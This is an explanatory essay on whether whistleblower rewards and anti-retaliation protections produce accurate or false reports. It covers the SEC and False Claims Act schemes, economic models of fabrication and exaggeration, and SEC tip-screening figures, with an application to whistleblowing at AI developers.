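# Whistleblower Rewards and Protections: Do They Produce Accurate Reports or False Ones?

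## What whistleblower rewards and protections are, and what counts as a false report

A whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses its illegal or improper conduct to someone able to act on it. *Whistleblowing*, Bigus and Momsen's survey of American and European law and of the research on it, uses roughly this definition. The recipient may be a manager, a journalist or a public official. A tip is information about suspected wrongdoing that someone gives to an authority, whether or not it proves true.

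Governments have two main legal tools for getting more tips. A whistleblower reward, or bounty, gives people a reason to report by paying them if their information leads to a successful enforcement action, usually with a share of the sum the authorities collect. An anti-retaliation protection removes a reason to keep quiet by forbidding employers to punish someone for making a report and providing a remedy if they do. The legal scholar Rodrigues, in *Optimizing Whistleblowing*, calls rewards carrots and protections shields.

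A law may offer whistleblowers rewards, protections, or both. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002, protects employees who report financial fraud but does not pay them for the report. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applies to much of the same misconduct and offers both rewards and protections. British employment law has long protected workers who report wrongdoing, but it does not offer them a share of any fine.

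Protections can also lead to payments, so they are easy to confuse with rewards. Rodrigues describes the case of Karlene Petitt, a Delta Air Lines pilot who reported pilot fatigue and improper training. The airline sent her to a psychiatrist, who diagnosed bipolar disorder, and the diagnosis kept her from flying for two years. Two other psychiatrists found no such disorder. An administrative law judge ruled that Delta had retaliated and awarded her $500,000 in back pay and damages. Delta denied retaliating and appealed. The award was compensation for retaliation, whereas a reward depends on what the authorities recover from the wrongdoer, and a whistleblower can collect one without having suffered any harm.

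### The two main American reward schemes

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, runs the reward programme that Dodd-Frank created, set out in section 78u-6 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. When an SEC action brings monetary sanctions of more than $1 million, the SEC must pay between 10 and 30% of the money it collects to the whistleblowers who volunteered original information that led to the result. If nobody pays the fine, there is no reward. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Whistleblowers supply information and may help the staff with it, but only the SEC can bring the case. The same section bars retaliation, with reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs as the remedies.

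The False Claims Act gives private people a much larger role. It covers fraud against the federal government, such as billing a public health programme for treatment that no patient received, and it lets a private person (the relator) sue on the government's behalf in a qui tam suit. Under section 3730 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the relator receives 15 to 25% of the proceeds if the Justice Department takes over the suit (intervention), and 25 to 30% if the relator continues alone and wins. If the suit rests mainly on information already public, the relator can receive no more than 10%. The Act also bars retaliation. According to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*, relators filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025, and new and existing qui tam cases accounted for over $5.3 billion of that year's $6.8 billion in settlements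 and judgments.

### Four kinds of report

"False report" can mean several things, and the differences matter for what a law should do and how an investigator should read a tip. In a hypothetical example, an AI company has published a policy promising to test every new model, before release, for its ability to break into computer networks. The company releases a model in March, and an engineer there reports to a regulator that the company skipped the test.

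Suppose that nobody ran the test, and that the engineer knows this because she was responsible for scheduling it. Her report is true.

Now suppose that an outside contractor ran the test in February and stored the results in a folder the engineer could not open. She searched the places where results normally go, asked a colleague who didn't know about the test either, and concluded that there had been no test. Her report is false, but she believes it, so it is an honest error.

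In a third version, the company ran the test but stopped it after 40 of the 100 planned tasks to meet the release date. The engineer knows about the 40 tasks but writes that the company did no testing, because she expects a regulator to ignore a complaint about a shortened test. Her report is an exaggeration because she has knowingly overstated a real problem. She could also describe the test accurately but exaggerate her certainty, for instance by writing that she saw an executive give the order when she only heard a rumour about it.

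Finally, suppose the engineer has read the full results of a properly completed test. Her manager has just refused her a promotion, and to cause trouble she reports that the test was skipped. Her report is a fabrication because she knows its central claim is false.

The regulator may receive the same letter in all four versions, which differ only in the facts and in what the engineer knew about them.

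These categories deliberately leave out motive, which is a reason to check a report more carefully but does not settle whether it is true. Rodrigues describes two competing popular images of the whistleblower, the hero who alone tells the truth and the employee with a grudge. She adds the sincere employee who is mistaken and the insider who took part in the wrongdoing. An engineer who wants revenge can still be right that the company skipped a test, and a public-spirited one can misread what is in a folder. Someone who took part in a fraud may know more about it than any innocent colleague.

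Laws differ in what they treat as a false report. The SEC statute denies an award to a whistleblower who "knowingly and willfully" makes a false statement, which covers fabrication and, as written, appears to cover exaggeration. An honest but mistaken tip needs no such penalty, because it rarely leads to a successful action and so rarely earns an award. Deciding whom to protect is harder, because an employer can retaliate long before anyone has established the facts. A belief standard protects a reporter who reasonably believed the report, even if it turns out to be wrong, while a fact standard protects her only if someone shows that the wrongdoing happened. The engineer who could not open the folder keeps her protection under a belief standard if her search was reasonable, but loses it under a fact standard.

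### Three measures of accuracy

Whether a reward or protection makes reporting "more accurate" depends on the measure used. At least three matter: the number of true reports, the share of reports that are true, and the number of false accusations that end in a penalty. These can move in opposite directions. The invented figures below compare an authority before and after it introduces a reward.

| | No reward | Reward, same staff | Reward, more investigators |
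|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 400 | 400 |
| True reports | 40 | 100 | 100 |
| Share that are true | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| False accusations that end in a penalty | 2 | 6 | 1 |

In both reward columns, the authority learns of 60 more real violations but the average report is less reliable, so supporters and opponents of rewards could both cite this table accurately. The third measure depends more on how reports are checked than on the reward. Overworked investigators punish more innocent people in the second column and better-staffed ones punish fewer in the third, although both receive the same reports. An authority could also push the share of true reports close to 100% by scaring off everyone who lacks documentary proof, but it would then hear about very few violations.

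Even the third measure misses some of the harm. An innocent company may pay lawyers for two years, or lose customers when news of an investigation leaks, before the authority drops the case without a penalty.

In practice nobody observes these quantities directly. Authorities count what happens to reports, not whether they were true. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note to Parliament from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), says that fewer than 1% of their whistleblowing cases led to financial penalties. Most disclosures led to supervisory action, where the regulator deals with a firm without bringing an enforcement case, so the low penalty rate doesn't mean the other 99% of whistleblowers were wrong. A true report can also lead to no action because the evidence is too weak or the violation too small. Some true reports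 never enter the figures because, as Rodrigues points out, no authority hears of a problem when a manager listens to an employee and fixes it.

### The dispute over rewards

Supporters of rewards argue mainly that they bring in better evidence. Insiders have seen the documents and attended the meetings, and many of them will risk a career only if the law offers something in return. Clifford Chance's *A sign of things to come* (2025) reports that the director of Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, has stressed the value of first-hand accounts as evidence and the savings they could bring. American officials can point to the sums that qui tam suits recover, which are good evidence that the suits bring in money but do not show how many unfounded suits were also filed.

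In their 2014 note, the FCA and PRA warned that rewards might attract "opportunists and uninformed parties" who pass on rumours or public information, and that innocent people's reputations could suffer. They also feared that some market participants would draw others into a conspiracy so they could report it, and that courts would distrust a witness who stood to gain from a conviction. They found no empirical evidence that American rewards had raised the number or quality of disclosures. That finding deserves limited weight today because it rested largely on visits and a staff secondment in autumn 2013, when the US agencies had made at most a handful of awards under Dodd-Frank. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, published a full rebuttal, *Creating an Effective Anti-Corruption Program* (2018).

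Several of the best-known objections to whistleblower rewards have little to do with false reports. Narine (2011), in *Legislative Proposals to Address the Negative Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provisions*, testified to Congress for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation. She raised five objections, none of which was that insiders would lie. She complained that employees would bypass companies' own reporting systems, and that a culpable insider could collect a bounty. In her example, a company fires an agent for paying bribes, and he then reports the company for those same bribes. Rewarding him may well be unjust, but his report is true.

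British officials have become more open to paying whistleblowers since 2014. The FCA's chief executive is now "not in principle opposed" to it, according to Linklaters' *A price on information*, and the tax authority has begun a strengthened reward scheme aimed at large-scale evasion and avoidance. Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* (2026) predicts that the scheme will bring in valuable intelligence but also risks attracting opportunistic reports. From October 2026 to 8 January 2027, the government is consulting on a reward scheme for the Serious Fraud Office (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Whistleblowing*, 2026). According to Ward-Brennan's *'Moral hazard'* (2026), the consultation covers whether to cap rewards and whether to make false reports under the scheme a crime.

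Lawyers disagree about the plan. Jo Mackie of the firm Michelmores told Ward-Brennan that it was "fundamentally flawed" because people would always question the motives of a paid whistleblower. The worry is that a jury might disbelieve true testimony because the witness stood to profit from it. *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers* (Hodge, 2026) reports that white-collar crime lawyers called the proposals a significant and "inevitable" step forward.

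Neither side has much evidence on how often people make false reports, and Rodrigues found no studies of the question in 2022. She checked a list of sources that an earlier theorist had cited for the danger, including a British commission, the Financial Times and a law firm, and found that they all raised the possibility of false reports without measuring how often they occurred. One article she cites in a footnote does suggest that whistleblowing is rarely frivolous or unreliable. Bigus and Momsen conclude from the economic literature that protections, as well as rewards, can lead to claims without merit. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work, for example, has a reason to become a whistleblower first.

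### Why the question matters for AI

Bigus and Momsen observe that insiders can often discover corporate misconduct earlier than enforcement agencies can. This applies strongly to AI companies, because a customer cannot tell whether a model's developer ran a safety test before release, cut it short or ignored the result. The evidence is in internal logs and messages. A fraud victim usually loses money and may eventually notice, but a skipped test may leave no trace outside the company until something goes wrong. If a developer crosses a legal limit or one it agreed to voluntarily, its staff may be the first or only witnesses.

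The American reward schemes fit this situation poorly because both pay whistleblowers a share of the money recovered, and a developer that breaks a voluntary promise may not owe a fine. California's SB 53, a state law on the largest AI developers, protects certain employees who report dangers but does not offer them rewards.

Having few witnesses also makes it more harmful to believe a false report or dismiss a true one. When few colleagues can confirm or contradict a report, an investigator will find it harder to tell an engineer with evidence from one with a grudge. Rodrigues asks how many false reports a society should tolerate to make sure that it hears a true one, and she applies the question to the Boeing 737 MAX, the airliner whose software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Would protection from dismissal have been enough to make an engineer who earned $60,000 a year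 and knew about the fault speak up, or would it have taken a bounty? She does not claim that the question has a definite answer, but argues that legislators should weigh the severity of the harm against the field's susceptibility to false claims before they choose between protections and rewards.

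## How a reward changes the decision to report truthfully or falsely

Whether the Boeing engineer needed a reward as well as protection from dismissal depends partly on the likely gains and losses from reporting. An insider who reports her employer immediately risks her salary and her prospects in the industry, while any reward may arrive years later or never. Someone who invents a report usually has a much smaller chance of collecting a reward, but may also have less to lose. Economists have tried to find out when a reward large enough to persuade an honest insider to report will also tempt someone to invent a report.

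### Two people deciding whether to report

Take an honest insider who knows about a real violation. Let R be the reward, p_T the chance that her true report succeeds and earns it, and c the personal cost of reporting, such as lost earnings and broken friendships, which she bears whether or not the report succeeds. If she cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, she reports when

p_T × R ≥ c

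A fabricator's false report succeeds with chance p_F. If it fails, there is a chance q that the authorities prove he lied and impose a penalty S, which could be a fine or the money equivalent of a prison sentence. Inventing the report also costs him c_F, for instance in the time it takes to forge documents. He reports when

p_F × R ≥ (1 − p_F) × q × S + c_F

Suppose, with invented figures, that reporting costs an honest insider $400,000 and that half of true reports succeed. She needs a reward of at least $800,000 to break even. The SEC pays 10 to 30% of what it collects, so it would have to collect at least $2.7 million to pay her that much, or $8 million if it paid the lowest share. Now suppose a fabricator spends $20,000 inventing a report that has only a 2% chance of success, and faces a 10% chance of a $200,000 penalty if it fails. His expected penalty is $19,600, which brings his total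 expected cost to $39,600, so he needs a reward of at least $1.98 million. A reward between $800,000 and $1.98 million would therefore lead the honest insider to report without making a false report worthwhile.

If 10% of false reports succeed, the fabricator's costs hardly change, at $38,000, but he is five times as likely to collect as before, so lying pays at rewards of $380,000 or more. No reward now attracts only the honest insider. A reward of $500,000 attracts only the fabricator, so a legislature that capped rewards at that level to discourage lying would deter honest insiders while lying still paid. Real people's costs vary, so the change would be more gradual, but in the same direction.

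The last three rows of the table show what happens if the authorities respond to the 10% success rate by catching liars more often, punishing them more heavily, or protecting honest insiders better.

| | Honest insider reports from | Fabrication pays from | Rewards that attract only the honest insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of false reports succeed | $800,000 | $1.98 million | $800,000 to $1.98 million |
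| 10% succeed | $800,000 | $380,000 | None |
| 10% succeed, chance of punishment (q) triples to 30% | $800,000 | $740,000 | None |
| 10% succeed, penalty (S) rises to $1 million | $800,000 | $1.1 million | $800,000 to $1.1 million |
| 10% succeed, honest insider's cost (c) falls to $150,000 | $300,000 | $380,000 | $300,000 to $380,000 |

Whether a safe range exists depends on quantities other than the reward. Of these, p_F has a particularly strong effect because the fabricator's whole cost is divided by it. The size of the reward determines only whether a law falls within that range, so the accuracy of the investigation matters more.

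Heavier penalties can also deter honest reports, an effect the table leaves out. Half of the honest insider's reports fail, and if investigators mistook her for a liar in 10% of those failures, the $1 million penalty would raise the reward she needs to $900,000.

The example also assumes a fabricator with little to lose, such as someone who expects to be dismissed anyway. If he risked the same $400,000 career as the honest insider, fabrication would not pay for any reward below $4.38 million, even with a 10% chance of success. Protection from retaliation therefore helps most when it reduces what honest insiders stand to lose without doing the same for fabricators, but a law cannot easily separate the two groups in advance.

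### Why false reports that succeed weaken deterrence

A false report that leads to a fine harms an innocent company and can also make other companies less likely to obey the law. Suppose a company would save $4 million by skipping a required safety test, and the fine for skipping it is $10 million. The authority fines half of the companies that skip the test and mistakenly fines 2% of those that run it. Skipping the test therefore raises the chance of a fine by 48 percentage points and the expected fine by $4.8 million, so the company runs the test. If false reports raise the share of innocent companies fined to 15%, skipping the test adds only 35 points, or $3.5 million. The company then saves more by skipping the test than it expects to lose in fines, even though the authority still fines half of the companies that skip it.

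Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, set out the general condition. If e1 is the chance that an innocent party is punished and e2 the chance that a guilty one escapes, a party that is indifferent to risk obeys the law when

fine ÷ gain from the violation > 1 ÷ (1 − e1 − e2)

Wrongful punishment and wrongful acquittal affect deterrence only through their sum, so one more of either weakens it equally. The paper traces this result to a 1986 article by the economist Png and shows that wrongful punishment does more damage if people dislike risk. In its laboratory experiments, where participants chose whether to steal from one another, both errors weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more.

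Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, use this reasoning to answer the complaint that rewards bring in false tips. They argue that compliance depends on how likely false reports are to succeed, not on how many there are. This is right about a company's incentives, but a large number of them can still do harm indirectly. If false reports take up so much of the investigators' time that a true report's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%, the honest insider in the worked example needs $1.6 million, and most of the safe range disappears.

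The link between wrongful punishment and deterrence is also weaker than the formula suggests. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, distinguishes a mistake about what someone did from a mistake about who did it. A driver who might get a ticket for someone else's speeding faces that risk at any speed, so it gives him no reason to speed. Fabricated reports can lead to either kind of mistake. If a resentful employee would invent a story about bribery whatever the company did, his lie costs the company money but doesn't change its decision about whether to run the safety test. If he would claim that the company skipped a test it had run, he removes part of the benefit of running it.

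Lando adds that people who can choose how carefully they comply often respond to the risk of error by taking more care. An AI developer worried about false accusations might keep signed records of every test. The risk clearly pushes people towards breaking the law only when errors are so common that extra care no longer affects the outcome. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, also dispute the conventional view that the two errors do equal damage. The formula is best read as a warning about false reports that a company cannot guard against by behaving well.

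### Givati: how false reports limit the best reward

In *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), the law professor Yehonatan Givati models both an employer's decision whether to break the law and an employee's decision whether to report. The employee suffers personally for reporting, and a false report has some chance of succeeding. Givati then looks for the reward that is best for society, counting the harm from violations and false reports and the harm to whistleblowers.

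In Givati's model, the best reward at first rises as false reports become more likely to succeed. Successful false reports make obeying the law less worthwhile, so the government has to make breaking it riskier. A larger reward does this because it encourages true reports more than false ones. With the starting figures above, an extra $100,000 of reward is worth $50,000 to someone with a true report and $2,000 to a fabricator. Once false reports are likely enough to succeed, however, a reward large enough to deter the employer would almost certainly bring in false reports as well, so the best reward drops to zero and the government accepts that some employers will break the law.

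The personal cost of reporting has a similar effect. As it rises, the government must pay more to get anyone to report. But this cost is a loss to society, because a ruined career benefits nobody, whereas the reward only moves money from one party to another. When the cost is very high, Givati finds it better to offer no reward and let the violation go unreported. This conclusion depends on how much harm the violation does, and it would be hard to defend for a violation that could kill people.

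In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) used the model to advise the SEC and the US tax authority on setting rewards. He suggested that young employees of a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers near retirement, because they lose more future earnings by reporting. He also argued that minor violations may call for larger rewards than serious ones if their penalties are small relative to the violator's gain. The two agencies' rules for setting rewards included none of the three factors he considered central: the violator's gain, what the whistleblower stands to lose, and the chance of success.

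In Givati's model, rewards are better than police and investigators when the risk of false reports is small enough, because rewards only transfer money while investigators use up labour. In practice, someone still has to check the tips, and the risk of false reports stays small only if they check them carefully.

De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, object that Givati assumes the government can observe the violator's gain, which it often cannot. When they drop that assumption, the best reward no longer has to rise with the average gain, and it tends to rise with the harm the violation does. They also add a drawback unrelated to lying, that employers may avoid hiring productive people who seem likely to report them. They acknowledge that direct evidence of this is hard to find because managers have no reason to admit it.

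### Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo: penalties, proof and court error

Givati's basic model has no penalty for a failed report, although he considers one in an extension. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) focuses on this penalty. In the simplest version of its model, a firm decides whether to break the law, and an employee sees what it did and decides whether to file a claim. If the court convicts the firm, the employee receives the reward. If the court acquits, he pays the penalty for a false claim, even if his claim was true. The employee files when his odds of winning exceed the penalty divided by the reward.

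If the reward is too large compared with the penalty, the employee reports the firm whether or not it is guilty. This weakens deterrence because honest firms also pay fines. If the reward is too small, he never reports and the firm always breaks the law. If the reward is between these levels, he reports only guilty firms.

The width of this middle range depends on how often the court errs. Suppose the penalty is $200,000 and there is no retaliation. If the court wrongly convicts 10% of innocent firms and wrongly acquits 10% of guilty ones, any reward from about $22,000 to $1.8 million produces only true claims. If both error rates are 40%, the range runs from about $133,000 to $300,000. A legislature could easily set a reward outside so narrow a range, so the paper concludes that reward schemes do not suit countries with weak or corrupt courts. A summary by the same authors on the economics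 site VoxEU repeats this advice.

Demanding stronger proof does not solve the problem. The court convicts fewer innocent firms but acquits more guilty ones, so true and false claims both become less likely to win. If employees always file under the current standard, tightening it too far can lead them never to file. More accurate fact-finding reduces both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and it is the only measure in the model that always helps.

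Retaliation adds a minimum to the reward, because no ratio of reward to penalty will persuade someone whose expected reward is smaller than the retaliation she expects. If P is the cost of retaliation, Buccirossi and colleagues show that a reward equal to the penalty plus twice P produces only true claims in this version of the model. With a penalty of $200,000 and retaliation costing $400,000, this comes to $1 million. Better protection lowers P, and their equations imply that it encourages true and false claims alike. (A summary table in the working paper has this effect the wrong way round.)

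This rule depends on two generous assumptions: that liars suffer the same retaliation as honest employees, and that every court is right more than half the time. When the authors add a separate trial for the whistleblower, the second assumption means that the court convicts most liars whose claims have failed. The worked example put the chance of conviction at 10%, and it could be lower still, because prosecutors must prove what the informant knew as well as what the firm did. Few informants could pay a fine as large as the rewards on offer, so the authors argue that large rewards require criminal penalties for false reporting. They suggest that Europe's milder penalties may explain some of its opposition to rewards.

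A false claim can also succeed outside court. De Mot and Mungan cite an older argument by Howse and Daniels that an opportunist could force a company to settle an unfounded claim to avoid bad publicity. The court makes no error in such a case because it never hears the evidence. The risk depends partly on who controls the claim, and a relator in a False Claims Act suit has more control than someone who sends the SEC a tip.

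A guilty company can also pay an employee not to report a real violation. If the company faces a 50% chance of a $10 million fine if reported, it would pay up to $5 million to avoid the report. An employee with the same chance of a $2 million reward expects $1 million from reporting, so a payment between $1 million and $5 million would benefit both. Buccirossi and colleagues oppose requiring employees to report internally before they can qualify for a reward, at least when top managers are the wrongdoers, because this gives those managers a chance to offer such a payment.

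### Exaggeration

In both models, a report is either true or false. An exaggerated report is harder to fit into them, because the part that is true raises its chance of success and makes the lie harder to prove. Investigators will find a violation, and a prosecutor would have to show that the informant knew it was smaller than she claimed.

A reward set as a percentage gives an insider a reason to overstate, because a larger violation brings a larger reward. Suppose she knows of a violation that would bring an $800,000 reward, and an accurate report has a 30% chance of success because busy investigators prefer bigger cases. Her expected reward is $240,000, which is less than the $400,000 that reporting costs her, so she keeps quiet. If she makes the violation sound larger, the chance might rise to 45% and the reward to $1.2 million. Her expected reward would then be $540,000, and a small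 risk of punishment would not change her mind.

When an informant exaggerates a real violation, the authority learns of wrongdoing it would otherwise have missed, but it may collect too much from the company or spend months looking for the part that never happened. The exaggeration increases the reward only if investigators fail to detect it, because the law pays a percentage of what the authority collects, not of what the informant alleges. Measuring the harm carefully removes the incentive to exaggerate for a larger reward. It does less to discourage exaggerating to get investigators' attention, a temptation that exists even without a reward.

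The SEC's $1 million sanctions threshold for awards gives insiders another reason to exaggerate. An insider who expects sanctions of $900,000 can collect nothing, while one who expects $1.1 million can collect up to $330,000. Near the threshold, a modest overstatement could determine whether she is paid.

### Moral motives, risk and honest mistakes

The models leave out much of what makes people report. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers and found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of cases, a financial one in 27% and a grudge in at least 33%, and many people had more than one. They thought money might have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. These figures come from famous cases in which the report succeeded, and only four of the 30 people used a legal process that could have paid them. The figures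 are reasonable evidence that many true reports do not depend on a reward, but they are almost no help in explaining why people make false ones, because a sample of successful whistleblowers leaves out most of the people who make them.

Moral motives can widen the safe range. If doing the right thing is worth $250,000 to the honest insider, she will report for a $300,000 reward even when 10% of false reports succeed, while fabrication is not worthwhile until the reward reaches $380,000. A grudge has the opposite effect. The fabricator's total cost in that case is $38,000, so if hurting his employer is worth that much to him, he will lie even under a law that offers protection but no reward.

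Payment may also weaken the moral motive to report. Fiorin, in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, asked staff at the Afghan education ministry to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work, and paid some of them for reporting absences. He found that payment can backfire because people dislike being paid to harm others. Beri and Baker describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting but still favour rewards. The ministry staff were reporting on co-workers who might be penalised for missing work, whereas an employee reporting a large fraud by her company may be less reluctant to take the money.

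Most people also dislike risk, which the basic model ignores. Suppose the honest insider and the fabricator each have $1 million in savings and a standard degree of risk aversion (logarithmic utility, in which each extra dollar matters less the more one has). The honest insider now needs a reward of about $1.07 million to report, instead of $800,000. If 2% of false reports succeed, the fabricator needs about $7.3 million instead of $1.98 million, because his chance of success is so small. If 10% succeed, he needs only about $490,000. Risk aversion therefore helps deter false reports when the system rejects nearly all of them, but at a 10% success rate the fabricator still needs a smaller reward than the honest insider.

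Honest error is a more serious problem, because a penalty for lying does not deter someone who believes her own report. Buccirossi and colleagues quote the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who doubted that the SEC programme would attract many fabrications, partly because informants submit tips under penalty of perjury. She worried instead that a large bounty "could motivate individuals to view honest conduct as suspicious".

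The worked example shows how this could happen even if nobody lies. Suppose the insider is unsure whether there was a violation, and a mistaken report has the same 2% chance of success as a fabricated one. At a reward of $800,000 she reports only if she is certain. At $1.2 million she reports if she is about 65% sure, and at $1.6 million if she is about 48% sure. All three rewards are too small to attract a fabricator, but the larger ones lead to many more mistaken reports. A tip from someone who is 48% sure may still be useful if she admits her doubts, but if she hides them to improve her chances, she is exaggerating rather than making an honest mistake.

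Measures such as advice suit honest error better than penalties do. Beri and Baker recommend that an AI whistleblower office include an advice service to help people work out whether they have reasonable cause to suspect a violation. An adviser might have told the engineer in the earlier example, who could not open the folder with the test results, to first ask whether an outside contractor had run the test.

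Because motives vary so much, the best policy depends on which ones are common. In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) studied how often a regulator should pursue tips, and how heavily it should punish the wrongdoers it catches, in a system without rewards. They compared employees who report to clear their consciences, to benefit society or to harm their employer. The best policy differed between the three, but it was generally neither to impose the heaviest possible penalties nor to pursue complaints routinely, even if pursuing them cost nothing.

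An employee who wants to clear her conscience may report even if she expects the regulator to do little. One who wants to benefit society has less reason to report if she expects no action, or a penalty that would do more harm than the violation. One who wants to hurt the company may be more likely to report when penalties are heavy and investigations are automatic, whether or not the company has done anything seriously wrong.

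## How the SEC filters tips, and what its figures show

In Givati's model, and in that of Buccirossi and colleagues, rewards work well only if false reports rarely succeed. The SEC pays a whistleblower only after it has screened the tip, investigated it, brought an enforcement action and separately reviewed the claim for an award. A fabricated tip is unlikely to pass all these steps. It is much harder to say how many people submit fabricated tips, because the SEC's published figures mostly count other things.

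### From tip to payment

Suppose an accountant at a listed software company tells the SEC that the company recorded $40 million in sales that never happened. To be eligible for an award, she has to submit the tip through the SEC's online portal or on a paper form, and declare under penalty of perjury that it is true to the best of her knowledge. She can stay anonymous only if a lawyer checks her identity and reviews the form before filing it.

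The declaration may deter a fabricator who fears prosecution, and a lawyer whose fee depends on an award has good reason to turn away a client with no evidence. Neither does much to prevent honest error, since the accountant can truthfully swear to a mistaken belief. The SEC's whistleblower office returned more than 3,000 hotline calls in fiscal 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), but its staff do not give legal advice, so an employee who is unsure whether she has seen a violation has to get help elsewhere.

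The tip then goes to the Office of Market Intelligence, a part of the SEC's enforcement division whose lawyers, accountants and market specialists sort whistleblower tips along with ordinary complaints and referrals. The total reached a record 53,753 in fiscal 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). That is about 147 a day, so the staff can hardly establish at this stage whether each one is true. They can see whether it concerns securities law and contains names, dates and documents that someone could check. This sorting is probably better at removing vague rumours than detailed lies, and it may discard a true tip from someone who describes the problem badly.

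If the enforcement staff open an investigation, they can subpoena the company's contracts and bank records and question its customers. A fabricated story will usually fail at this stage, because real customers will confirm that they bought the software and the bank records will show that they paid. An exaggerated story is more likely to hold up, because part of it is true. The staff use the informant's account mainly to find evidence. In one case from fiscal 2025, the SEC credited a whistleblower with explaining complicated transactions, identifying witnesses and documents, and helping the staff prepare subpoenas.

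The SEC closed 1,095 matters after investigation that year, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results and Priorities Fiscal Year 2025*. Some may have started with false tips, and others may have involved real violations that the staff could not prove or did not think worth pursuing.

To obtain a sanction, the SEC must either persuade a judge that a violation more likely than not took place or get the company to settle. A settlement is the weaker check because an innocent company might pay to end the bad publicity. However, the officials who negotiate it have already seen the company's records.

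Suppose the SEC wins an order for $12 million and collects $9 million of it. It posts a notice on its website, as it does for every action with sanctions of more than $1 million, and the accountant has 90 days to apply for an award. Lawyers in the whistleblower office ask the investigators for declarations about what she contributed, then make a recommendation. Two other groups of SEC lawyers usually review it before a claims panel issues a preliminary decision. She can contest that decision, any commissioner can ask for a further review, and if the SEC finally turns her down, she can appeal to a federal court. This process determines whether her information helped, not whether it was true. It would prevent someone who sent in an invented story about the company from taking credit when the SEC found something else.

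The SEC presumes that a whistleblower should get the full 30% if that is no more than $5 million and nothing she did counts against her, so the accountant would probably receive $2.7 million. In fiscal 2024, the SEC applied this presumption in about 90% of cases where the maximum award was $5 million or less. In fiscal 2025, it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report and four because the whistleblower had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. The penalty for delay may lead some people to report before they are sure of their facts, a trade-off that laboratory experiments have examined.

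The SEC therefore pays only when it has collected money on evidence that its own staff have gathered and checked. An export-controls bill in Congress would copy this design. The rule can leave honest informants unpaid. In fiscal 2025, one whistleblower had saved the staff significant time and qualified for an award, but received nothing because the SEC had collected no money by the time of its final order.

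### Tips and awards since 2023

The number of tips has risen every year since 2022, but two people account for a large part of the total. The table combines figures from the SEC's annual reports with fiscal 2023 award totals from Wang (2026), *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From two people | From everyone else | People awarded | Total awarded |
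|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 | 68 | $600 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Just under 11,000 | 47 | $255 million |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 | 48 | $60 million |

Together, the pair sent an average of 38 tips a day in 2024. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Top Takeaways SEC Whistleblower Annual Report* (2024) therefore questioned whether that year's total was a record. The total had doubled from 12,322 tips in fiscal 2022, while the number from everyone else had apparently fallen. Another firm's commentary, Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out*, concluded that the programme was levelling off.

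The figures for 2025 contradict that conclusion. The total rose by only 8% because the two heavy filers sent fewer tips than before. Without them, the number of tips rose by roughly 37%, from just under 11,000 to about 15,000. The SEC rounds its figures, so the true increase could be some way above or below that, but it was several times the 8% rise in the total. The totals therefore showed a boom in 2024 that did not exist and hid most of the growth in 2025.

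The SEC has not said whether any of the two people's tips were useful, or why tips from everyone else increased. There may have been more fraud, more advertising by law firms, or more people reporting weak suspicions, but the number of tips alone is not enough to tell which of these happened.

Investors, competitors and market analysts can submit tips as well as employees, and 38% of those who received awards in fiscal 2024 were outsiders. SEC figures for 2025 show that 27% of tips alleged offering fraud, meaning fraud in the sale of investments, which a customer who has lost money may be as likely to report as an insider. So even a reliable accuracy rate for SEC tips might not show how accurately engineers or accountants report on their own employers.

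The SEC made awards to 48 people in fiscal 2025, issued final denials to 275 and barred five from the programme. About 15% of the people who got a final decision that year received an award. In fiscal 2026, awards rose to 65, worth more than $158 million, according to Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, a summary by a law firm that represents whistleblowers.

### Why awards divided by tips does not measure accuracy

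Dividing 48 awards by 27,000 tips gives a success rate of about 0.18%, or one in 560. Leaving out the two heavy filers raises the rate to about one in 310 without changing the quality of the other tips. That is one reason to distrust the rate, which a critic might take as evidence that nearly all tips are worthless.

The awards made in a given year also stem from tips submitted in earlier years, because an investigation, a lawsuit and a review of the claim come first. Successful claimants may then wait to be paid. In fiscal 2025 the SEC awarded about $60 million but paid $170 million, presumably in large part on awards from earlier years.

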